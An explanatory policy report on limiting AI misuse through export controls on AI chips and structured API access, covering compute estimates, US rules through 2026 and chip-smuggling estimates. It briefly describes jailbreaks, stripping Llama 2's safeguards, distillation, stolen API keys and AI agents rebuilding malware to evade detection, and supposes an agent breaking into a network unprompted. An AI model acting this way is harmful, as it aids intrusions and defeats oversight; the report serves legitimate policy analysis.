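# Controlling access to AI chips and model APIs to limit misuse

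## The two points of control and the misuse they are meant to stop

Governments and companies limit who can use advanced artificial intelligence (AI) at two main points. Governments, chiefly that of the United States, decide which foreign buyers may have the specialised computer chips that AI needs. The companies that develop the strongest AI models keep them on computers they control, give customers access over the internet, and refuse customers and requests they judge dangerous. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, offered its GPT-3 language model through an online interface in 2020. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) traces that choice partly to commercial motives and partly to a fear that people would use a freely downloadable copy for harm, such as mass-producing disinformation. In October 2022 the United States banned sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant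 to AI.

### How a model is made and run

In practice, a modern AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that set the strength of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. During training, the developer runs huge quantities of text, images or other data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the output. Using the finished model to compute an answer from a new input is called inference.

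Training a model and running it to answer requests (inference) both use compute, a shorthand for computing work and the chips that do it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, including data and specialised staff as well as computing. A single training run takes far more compute than a single answer, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that providers answer so many requests that inference takes up most AI compute. Amazon's cloud business had estimated the share at 90% of its own workload. A government that withholds chips therefore limits how many people a developer can serve as well as how large a model it can train.

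Chips are easier to control than model weights. Somebody has to make, ship and install a chip, and a seller can refuse to supply it, whereas anyone who holds a weights file can easily copy it. Sastry and colleagues base much of their case for governing compute on this contrast, since data, algorithms and trained models are all easy to share. Governments can act on chips before a model exists. After that, the main way to keep control is to keep the weights private and let people use the model remotely.

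### One request, from user to chip

A programmer who asks a model to search software for security flaws may intend to repair them or to break in through them, and the request could read the same either way.

A user begins by opening an account with a provider, which gives the provider its earliest chance to refuse. It can ask who she is and what she wants the model for. Shevlane calls such measures procedural use controls. In his example, a developer who wants to keep a language model from being used for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, or could simply vet applicants and turn away those who plan to diagnose patients. Some providers also use vetting to give approved customers a less restricted version than the public gets.

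Her software then sends the request to the provider's API (application programming interface), which lets outside programs send inputs to the model and receive its outputs. A chat website works in much the same way. The request includes an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to bill. Since every request has to pass through the API, the provider can check all of them. The measures in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) include automatic filters on both inputs and outputs, with human review where a provider needs more certainty. Many of these filters are safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that block whatever they score as harmful.

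A request that passes the filters reaches a data centre, where chips hold the model's weights in memory and compute the answer. The developer may also have trained the model itself to refuse certain requests. When the model answers, the provider can record the exchange and later close the account if the pattern of use starts to look criminal. It can also withdraw a capability from all users. Shevlane considers this last power important because developers are bad at predicting what a new system will do in the world. In a shorter piece, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, he connects it to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects are clear, nobody can reverse them.

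Governments can also restrict access at other points on the same route. A manufacturer that wants to sell the most advanced chips abroad may need an American export licence. A data centre owner may also rent its chips to a developer in another country, which lawyers call remote access. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that for some years Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips appeared free to rent time on them in Southeast Asia. The US Commerce Department moved against this with a rule in November 2026. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as a significant shift, because the department had previously advised that its export rules did not cover computing capacity sold as a service. Earlier in 2026, the US government had also imposed controls at the model interface by restricting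 foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the most advanced models of the American company Anthropic.

A licensing officer and a provider work with very different information. The officer can examine the buyer of a shipment and, in some cases, a list of remote users. Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has required this list from exporters who seek case-by-case review of certain chip sales to China. It covers remote users in China and several other countries (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). But the officer decides before anyone has typed a request. The provider decides after seeing the request and the customer's history, so it can allow the repair and refuse the break-in if it can tell them apart.

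### Models that anyone can download

All of the provider's powers depend on keeping the weights private. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the programmer can download them, run the model on her own machine without an account or filter, and retrain it until it stops refusing. Bengio and colleagues add that developers cannot recall weights after release, and that misuse becomes harder to trace because it happens outside any monitored environment.

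Shevlane explains the difference by treating a model as both information that people can inspect and copy and a tool that they can use. An API lets people use the tool without giving them the information. He doubts that publishing part of the information is a workable middle course. Researchers at Microsoft tried something similar with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output they considered often offensive, by releasing the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The model was useless to people who could not replace that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had the whole chatbot, including its offensive output.

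Downloaded models still need chips to run. But the American controls of October 2022 concentrated on data-centre chips and made exceptions for consumer products such as gaming chips. Sastry and colleagues warned that consumer chips were becoming powerful enough for some of the uses the controls were meant to prevent.

### Three kinds of unwanted user

Misuse is a person's deliberate use of a model to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues call it malicious use and distinguish it from malfunction, in which a system fails to work as its developer or user intended. A thief who instructs an AI agent, a system that can run programs and act online with little supervision, to break into a company's network is misusing it. If the agent breaks in unprompted while working for an honest customer, that is a malfunction. Controls on access mostly address bad intent, and a check on this customer's identity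 or motives would have found nothing wrong.

People with bad intent fall into roughly three groups. The first is criminals, who use finished models for fraud, theft and extortion. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a network of fake dating apps and several break-ins by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. In one case, the intruders used a single stolen developer credential to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. They also took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press for a ransom. Such criminals don't need to own advanced chips or train models, because they can use their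 own account or someone else's.

State agencies do similar things more patiently and usually with particular targets in mind. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking operator whose methods match those of Russian state espionage and whose activity fits public reporting on the hacking group Midnight Blizzard. The operator went after more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was especially interested in military drones. AI agents checked whether security products had detected the operator's malware and, if so, modified and rebuilt it until the detections stopped.

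Technical skill is becoming a poor guide to which group an intruder belongs to. In the same publication, Anthropic concludes that AI has collapsed the gap in labour and tools that used to separate state operations from lone individuals. Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk users are now distinguished from low-risk ones by orchestration, roughly the ability to make AI systems and tools work together through a whole operation, rather than by technical knowledge. Two undergraduates at a Chinese university took part in one espionage effort against about fifty organisations, including several government agencies. These findings are Anthropic's own descriptions of users it caught, and it says its published cases are not typical misuse. They show what such people can do but give little indication of how many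 others escaped notice.

The third unwanted user is a rival state that wants its companies or laboratories to build strong models. It lacks compute in bulk, since large-scale training often takes thousands of specialised chips in one cluster. This is misuse only in a loose sense, because a Chinese company that trains a model has not yet harmed anybody, and most of its customers may want help with homework or accounts. The United States is concerned about what a rival's armed forces and security services could later do with such models, and about losing its lead. The Bureau of Industry and Security speaks of maintaining US "technological superiority". Chip controls are therefore based on a prediction about a whole country, whereas an API control can be based on what a particular customer has done.

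Chip controls therefore mainly target rival states, while API controls mainly target criminals and foreign agencies. Refusing to ship ten thousand chips to Shanghai does not stop a fraudster in Lyon from buying API access with a credit card, and closing the fraudster's account does not slow a laboratory that trains its own models.

This division has exceptions. A rival developer can use an API for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to copy some of its abilities. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) names Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese laboratories accused of copying Anthropic's models in this way. Criminals can get around a provider's customer checks by stealing a legitimate customer's API key. One French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign against European political parties and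 media entirely on stolen keys, and mixed his traffic with that of the keys' owners. A state agency can do without foreign APIs altogether if its own country makes good models, so chip controls also have some bearing on espionage.

### Who is stopped, for how long, and at what cost

A control on chips or on an API is worth having if it stops people whose misuse would matter, for long enough to make a difference, without placing an unreasonable burden on others. Each of these conditions is easy to misjudge.

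The effect of an access control depends on what the people it blocks could still do with other tools available to them. Researchers call the difference between what someone could do with the restricted tool and what they could do without it marginal risk. Counts of refused requests or blocked shipments are a poor measure of who is stopped, because some of the people behind them will have gone elsewhere. Banning an account only briefly delays a criminal who switches to an equally good downloadable model, but it may stop a less capable criminal who cannot set one up.

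Few of these barriers are permanent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that downloadable models trail the best private ones by only several months, which limits how long any provider's refusal can keep an ability out of circulation. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* notes that Western export controls during the Cold War delayed the other side's technology without preventing it, and concludes that policymakers should expect chip controls to slow China's progress but not stop it. The value of a delay depends on its use. A few months can be enough to repair a known software flaw before attackers get the means to exploit it, but they are worth far less against a state that plans its armaments over decades.

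The burden of these controls falls largely on people who mean no harm. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) calls this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff: any intervention that makes harmful use harder is liable to hinder some legitimate use too. For example, a filter may mistake a programmer repairing her own software for an attacker and refuse to help. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists several things users lose when no open-weight model is available, including the ability to run a model where sensitive data must stay on the premises or the internet is unreliable, and to adapt one to a language that commercial developers neglect. Security teams also lose the chance to inspect and modify a model on their own systems. The costs of chip controls include compliance expenses and lost foreign sales for American firms. Both kinds of control can also concentrate power in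 whoever grants access, although Shevlane replies that developers could hand those decisions to outside bodies or governments could regulate them.

Weighing such drawbacks against the harm prevented requires measuring both. In 2023, *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* still listed empirical estimates of this tradeoff, for example for language model filters, as future research.

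## Theory: what control of chips and interfaces could achieve

Even without such estimates, theory gives some idea of the most that either kind of control could achieve.

### Why chips are governable

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI because it can be detected, withheld and measured, and because very few firms can make it.

Large clusters of chips are detectable. Amazon announced a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Such a facility needs building permits and a large power supply, and satellites can photograph it. Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds them can stop others from using them, if necessary by unplugging them. Two people cannot use the same computing time, whereas any number can use the same algorithm, such as the RSA encryption algorithm,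 which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. Finally, a regulator can quantify compute by counting chips and looking up their speed, which nobody can do with a research team's talent.

Production of advanced chips is extremely concentrated. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC did about 90% of the world's contract manufacturing of the most advanced chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. Sastry and colleagues also estimate that high-end AI chips were only about one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022, so a rule can cover them and leave almost all other computing unaffected.

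These properties have limits, most of which Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. A government could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. Satellite photographs do not show what the chips are computing, and finding out would require reports from the owner, which raises privacy concerns. Exclusion works only as well as the checks on resale, which smugglers already evade. The market could also become less concentrated, since denying a country chips gives it a strong reason to build its own supply chain. Because such controls are blunt, Sastry and colleagues would reserve them for harms too large for anyone to make amends.

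Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues make the most ambitious proposal to build on these properties in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). Their "Compute Pause Button" would be a worldwide system that could halt any training run above a set amount of computing. Chips would have built-in caps or need a licence to keep working, a registry would track them from factory to data centre, and governments would limit production and exports. They do not assume the political will exists, and they concede that some of the hardware is not ready. They also expect better algorithms to make any fixed threshold obsolete, so a panel of experts would have to keep revising the threshold.

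### What a shortage of chips can stop

The pause button would act on training, but most misuse involves running a model that somebody else has already trained, which takes far less compute. Suppose a model uses 100 billion (10^11) weights to produce each token, a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Engineers call these weights the active parameters, because some models use only part of their weights for any given token. Each active weight takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so one token takes 2 × 10^11 operations and a billion tokens take 2 × 10^20. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly an H100 at full speed, would need 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days, to produce a billion tokens.

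The model needs at least three H100s, because 10^11 weights at two bytes each take up 200 gigabytes and each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. It needs more if it also has idle weights. An eight-chip server would process the billion tokens in about seven hours.

In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data. To estimate the cost of a training run, Sastry and colleagues assume that an H100 does useful work 30% of the time and rents for about $5.60 an hour. The table also applies both figures to running a model.

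| Task | Operations | One chip at full speed | Approximate rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing a billion tokens | 2 × 10^20 | 2.3 days | $1,000 |
| Training GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 | 630 years | $100 million |
| A training run of 10^26 operations | 10^26 | 3,200 years | $500 million |

A frontier training run of 10^26 operations or more therefore takes at least 500,000 times as much work as the billion tokens. At 30% utilisation, a developer with 100,000 chips could finish it in about 39 days, while one with 10,000 would need more than a year, so a shortage of chips is a serious obstacle at that scale. But a single AI agent producing 50 tokens a second without a break would write a billion tokens in about 230 days. A criminal gang could run several such agents on one rented server without any export office noticing. Sastry and colleagues accept that individual copies of a model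 need so little compute that finding the computers that run them is extremely difficult.

Surveillance of a whole population falls somewhere in between. A government that wanted a model of this size to read 10,000 tokens a day from each of 100 million people would need about 2,300 chips at full speed, or about 7,700 at 30% of that speed. That many chips would be hard to buy secretly, but they are less than a tenth of the 100,000-chip cluster, so a state with enough compute to train frontier models would have enough for this too.

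Some dangerous models may not need a large cluster for training. Sastry and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures better than people can and took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. The 2023 US executive order on AI partly allowed for this by requiring developers to report models trained on biological sequences with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general threshold.

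### Why the limit keeps moving

The sums in the table also change from year to year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) relates investment to performance with the formula p = f_a(f_h(i)). An investment of i dollars buys a number of operations, which depends on the price of hardware (f_h). Those operations yield a model of performance p, which depends on the quality of the algorithms (f_a). Both functions improve with time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

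Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of gains in efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model than before. In their example, a large investor is the first to train a model with some "Capability X". After further gains in efficiency, a medium-sized company can train one too, and eventually so can an individual. By then the large investor has a better model. Its lead may even grow, because the biggest developers have raised their spending faster than others and increasingly keep their algorithms secret. The lead shrinks when performance approaches a ceiling, beyond which a better score no longer makes the model more useful.

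The delay that a chip control causes can be roughly estimated. Suppose that a control leaves a developer with a quarter of the compute it would otherwise have had, and that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every nine months, the rate that Pilz and colleagues report for image recognition between 2012 and 2022. The developer must wait for two halvings, so it still reaches every level of performance, but 18 months late for as long as the shortage lasts. Algorithms for language models may improve at a different rate, and a developer that cannot learn its rivals' algorithms would wait longer.

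Whether an 18-month lag counts as success depends on the goal. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. Limiting how many players can build the most advanced systems is a frontier target, and export controls can help with it. Keeping terrorists from getting help with smallpox is a fixed-capability target, and the cost of reaching that capability keeps falling. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land was a suspect. She notes that export controls cannot stop someone from stacking eight chips in a basement.

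### Structured access

Preventing misuse by someone with modest computing needs therefore depends mainly on controlling the interface. Shevlane calls this approach structured access. It aims to prevent people from using the system harmfully and from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reproducing it. The second aim matters because a model's safeguards are little use if anyone can retrain it. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety features of Llama 2 Chat, a downloadable model from Meta, with one graphics processor and $200.

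OpenAI's rules for GPT-3 show how a provider can try to prevent harmful use. The company considered some uses generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage. It banned others, such as spam, and judged sensitive ones, such as writing social media posts, case by case. Companies that built products on GPT-3 could narrow its use further. Shevlane describes a mathematics chatbot whose code places each user's question after a few examples, one of which shows the chatbot declining a question about an American election. The hope is that the model will follow the pattern and decline other off-topic questions. OpenAI can also monitor the incoming prompts for signs that the chatbot is being used outside its stated purpose.

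The other aim depends on keeping the weights private, which includes defending them against theft. Distillation remains possible even then, so Shevlane suggests a quota on queries. He also surveys ways to protect a model that runs on the user's own hardware, as it must in a driverless car without a reliable connection. One makes the model so sensitive to changes in its weights that retraining ruins it. Another makes it work well only with a secret key. He thinks such protection is hard to achieve and that structured access should be provided through the cloud.

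Structured access has weaknesses even in theory. A quota that hinders someone copying a model also restricts honest customers with large workloads, and any answer a provider sells could be used to train a copy. More importantly, a provider can only control its own model. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) expect some developers to go without safeguards, partly because safeguards can make a product worse. They cite the French company Mistral, which released some weights without safeguards so that users could test and refine their own moderation.

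Researchers also disagree about how controlling access affects the distribution of power. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, object that the developer of a closed model decides alone what behaviour is acceptable, whereas open weights let others decide differently. Shevlane argues that open release lets each user do as she likes but gives her no say over what anyone else does. He also doubts that the weak gain most from wide availability, since selling handcuffs to everybody would not spread the power to make arrests, and an employee cannot turn a workplace surveillance system on her boss. This is a fair point about surveillance tools, but it seems less convincing for a tool that helps someone write software or read a contract.

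### Measuring against what people could already do

Kapoor and colleagues describe how to assess the marginal risk of open models compared with closed models and older technologies such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists the six steps of their framework. An analyst specifies the threat, then assesses how large the risk is and how good the defences are without open models. She then presents evidence of the risk that open models add, considers how hard that added risk is to defend against, and states her assumptions and uncertainty. For fraudulent emails, she would have to show that open models help criminals who already write convincing messages fool more people, and that spam filters cannot keep up.

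In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues surveyed research on seven kinds of misuse, including bioweapons, disinformation and scams, and found that for most of them past studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk. They considered it low for automated searches for software flaws, where defenders had long used similar tools, but expected that assessment to change as models improved. The intrusions that Anthropic described in 2026 involved much more than finding flaws.

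Estimates of how much risk a model adds depend heavily on the baseline. A company that offers a model through an API can argue that it adds little risk because a downloadable model is nearly as good, and the publisher of the downloadable model can make the same argument by pointing to the API. Both may be right, and the public may still be in more danger than before either model existed. Comparing a model with its alternatives is useful for deciding on a single release or ban, but a government that wants to know how risk has changed over several years needs a fixed starting date.

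### Restriction as a way to buy time

If an ability will spread anyway, restricting it is useful because it gives everyone else time to adapt. Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm that a given ability causes once it has spread to a given extent. They argue that controls on the models themselves will become less practical as developers multiply, and they cite an estimate that 29 organisations had already trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. Adaptation can happen at several stages. For example, if criminals use AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff, the company can make employees' contact details harder to find. It can also train staff to recognise the emails and limit who can open sensitive files. Finally, it can plant false documents among its files to mislead whoever buys stolen ones.

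Toner calls the interval between a frontier model and its widely available equivalent an adaptation buffer. She argues that governments should use it to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and help operators of critical infrastructure prepare. She supports limited measures to lengthen the buffer and sees value in developers keeping new frontier models private for a while. She opposes trying to hold back dangerous abilities indefinitely, because the effort would become more invasive and less effective every year.

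Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are more skeptical of restriction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They think restriction can gain a few months at most and is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat it and catch society unprepared. Still, they accept that brief restrictions might help defenders, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

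Adaptation also has limits. Pilz and colleagues warn that some abilities may favour the attacker so heavily that a better model does not help the defender. Even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. They want governments to prepare ways to restrict such abilities. Adaptation may also be too slow. If several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and geopolitical upheaval, Toner admits, "I don't particularly like our chances".

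The time gained is also useful only to institutions that can act quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan want new laws, funding and cooperation between agencies, but acknowledge that the US federal government is not known for its competence at this. A hospital that takes two years to replace its software gains little from a four-month delay. This seems a better argument for a longer delay than for none, and on this point the two camps disagree less than they appear to. Toner reports that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want open releases held back by only a year or two.

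### How long protection lasts

Controls delay misuse of a particular dangerous ability until users defeat the safeguards, the weights leak, or somebody publishes a model equally good at the harmful task, whichever happens first. Bernardi and colleagues give reasons to expect each of these. Jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, already work on many systems. Meta's original Llama model leaked online a week after the company began sharing it with researchers on request. The cost of matching an existing model keeps falling.

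These failures differ in how much a provider can do about them. It can fix a jailbreak and ban the people who used it, which may restore protection, but it cannot recall published weights. Theft falls between the two, because a foreign intelligence agency that steals the weights may well keep them to itself, in which case the model's safeguards still hinder ordinary criminals. Protection also lasts longer against some users than others, since not every criminal can set up a downloadable model.

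Improving one defence may add very little protection if another is about to fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that jailbreaks end the protection at a rate of 0.05 a month, theft of the weights at 0.01 and publication of an equally capable model at 0.10, all independently. The combined rate is 0.16, so protection lasts about six months on average. Halving the jailbreak rate extends this to a little over seven months, while halving the publication rate extends it to about nine. A provider whose model is only slightly ahead of the downloadable ones therefore gains little from perfecting its filters. Filters and security for the weights matter much more when no downloadable model comes close.

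The main way chip controls could limit misuse is indirect, by delaying the publication of capable models. If they slow a foreign developer that publishes its weights, criminals have to wait longer to download a model as capable as those behind restricted APIs. The benefit ends once another developer with enough chips publishes one.

### More ability from the same model

The rule assumes that a model's abilities stay fixed after training, but recent work questions this. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that do not come from a better underlying model. A user can let the model reason for longer, let it make many attempts, or add a scaffold (software that gives it tools and divides up its work). Some organisations can also add assets the developer never had, such as a government's classified data.

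In one of their examples, a technique for combining many attempts made a small downloadable model, Qwen3-4B, perform as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. In another, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A scaffold around Google DeepMind's model produced Big Sleep, the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown software flaw. Anyone can copy a scaffold once its recipe is known, and criminals and spies can also build their own. Goemans and colleagues cite one that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Anthropic's Claude Code in autumn 2025.

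Better use of weaker models can let a downloadable system match the restricted one sooner. It can also make a model dangerous long after its publication, when no one can withdraw it. But a good scaffold often works even better with a stronger model, and Goemans and colleagues themselves say that controls on the model remain relevant.

Longer reasoning also takes more chip time. If a weaker model needed 100 times as many tokens for the same attack, and each token took as much computing as in the earlier example, the $1,000 job would cost $100,000 and occupy an eight-chip server for about three months. That might deter a lone amateur, but probably not a successful ransomware gang. A smaller model would also cost less per token.

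*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and that the 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26. Neither threshold counts the computing a model uses after training. Ansari describes a hypothetical ability that takes 10^26 training operations in one design but only 10^24 in another, which makes up the difference with repeated attempts and longer reasoning.

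Ansari also rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting what models do once they are running. Major providers already use the technology behind fifteen of them commercially. The ratings are largely one person's judgement, although a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five. None of the twenty is adequate against a state that runs the model on its own computers, because the state would be operating the system meant to restrain it.

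## Export rules on AI chips and estimates of how far they leak

A state needs chips to run AI models on its own computers, and since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best ones out of China. It has revised its export rules several times, often to close gaps that buyers and sellers had found.

### The rules up to January 2026

The October 2022 controls covered chips above certain levels of performance. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the controls from a Washington think tank, identifies two miscalculations. Officials underestimated what a developer could do with large numbers of weaker chips, inefficient as that is. They also relied too heavily on limiting the speed at which chips exchange data, because manufacturers could understate that speed or make it adjustable after the sale. Within a year, Huawei was selling a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from a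 Chinese factory, well past the 14 to 16 nanometres at which the controls had drawn the line. (Smaller numbers mean denser circuits.)

The Commerce Department tightened the controls in October 2023. Its Bureau of Industry and Security said the aim was to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture chips critical for military advantage. The new rules also barred exporting chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China.

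Nvidia responded with the H20, a weaker chip that complied with the limits. *Diversion and resale* (2026), the research group Epoch AI's study of smuggling, estimates Chinese purchases of the H20 at almost $18 billion, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, measured here in 8-bit operations per second. In April 2025 the department required a licence for the H20 as well. It lifted the restriction in July, but China then limited imports of the chip.

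The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, shortly before it left office. The rule would have created a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers, with new controls on the weights of some models. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The administration formally repealed the rule in November 2026 and also removed the export category for model weights.

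The department then relaxed its rules in January 2026 on selling chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. It had presumed that it would refuse a licence, but now it considers each application on its merits. The Bureau of Industry and Security attached several conditions. A company's total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample to confirm its performance. Enforcement also depends partly on recipients in China, which must run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, verifying who a customer is and who owns it, to keep out unauthorised remote users.

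By 11 May 2026 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China.

### Rented chips and the 12 million threshold

All of these rules concerned the sale of chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, covers chips outside China that Chinese companies use over a network. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre provides, or will provide, a "significant volume" of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.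 The threshold for a significant volume is 12 million units of total processing performance.

Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. A multiplication and the addition that follows it count as two operations. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre crosses the threshold of 12 million TPP with its 758th H100. National Law Review reaches the same figure, which it converts to 95 servers of eight chips. With newer Nvidia chips, it takes only 334 B200s or 223 B300s. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy more than twice the threshold amount of TPP a year without a licence.

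A cluster of this size is small for training but large for most other uses. At 30% utilisation, 758 H100s would take about 14 years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. The same chips could run nearly 23,000 AI agents around the clock, each producing 50 tokens a second from a model with 100 billion active weights. The department cites cyber-espionage and weaponised disinformation among its reasons for the rule, and a group of hackers could do a great deal of both without approaching the threshold.

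Exporters' know-your-customer (KYC) duties now extend to their customers' customers. The exporter must obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers, including whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide this information, the department presumes that the exporter knew of the prohibited use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the duty covers some customers from other countries, such as a firm that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company. Data centres that already provide this much computing to such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, are exempt.

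The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion, unless the recipient or its parent company is headquartered in the United States.

Providers cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a single pool of chips across several sites. But a Chinese company that rents 700 chips from each of ten unconnected providers would seem to fall outside the rule. It could not easily train a large model that way, though it could run one. The gap is larger in the United States itself. National Law Review points out that the text does not cover a Chinese company renting chips in an American data centre, because those chips have never been exported.

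The legal basis for restricting remote access is also contested. The department says that since 2023 the phrase "for an entity" has covered any Chinese company that remotely uses more than half of a foreign data centre's computing power, and it advises companies that have broken the rule under this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such assertions significant but contestable. WilmerHale notes that the department had earlier lobbied for a law to extend its powers, apparently because it believed it needed one. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the House of Representatives passed that bill, the Remote Access Security Act, in January 2026.

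Congress may soon settle some of this. The reporter Maggie Eastland wrote in December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. None of the three was yet law. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, for at least 18 months, and includes provisions against remote access. After a period of negotiation with allied governments, the MATCH Act would further restrict the chipmaking machines that foreign firms such as ASML can sell to China. Its drafters made a late concession, replacing a ban on servicing machines already in China with a requirement for American permission. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips.

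### Estimating what gets through

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to about 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of China's total compute and 3% of the world's. At the upper end, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

Smuggled chips have to be diverted from a lawful supply chain and then sold to a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimates the total twice, once from evidence of diversion outside China and once from evidence of resale inside it. Each estimate comes from a simulation that repeatedly draws random values for the uncertain inputs and produces a range of totals.

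To estimate diversion, the researchers compiled a list of twelve alleged cases from indictments and press investigations, with about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100e between them. They then reduced this number, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, and raised it to allow for smuggling that nobody noticed. In simplified form:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

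The estimate depends most on the share of smuggling that investigators detect, which nobody knows. Epoch AI uses a median of 25% and a 90% range of 10% to 80%, although a footnote gives the upper end as 60%. The median is based partly on research into other crimes, since investigators detect roughly 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. One reason to expect a higher rate than for drug smuggling is that when investigators catch a repeat offender, his records can reveal earlier shipments that got through.

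The median estimate for diversion is about 530,000 H100e. At a detection rate of 25%, that implies about 130,000 H100e of known and genuine smuggling. The table holds the 130,000 fixed and changes only the detection rate.

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 530,000 |
| 50% | 265,000 |
| 80% | 165,000 |

The same list of cases is therefore compatible with a serious leak and with a modest one.

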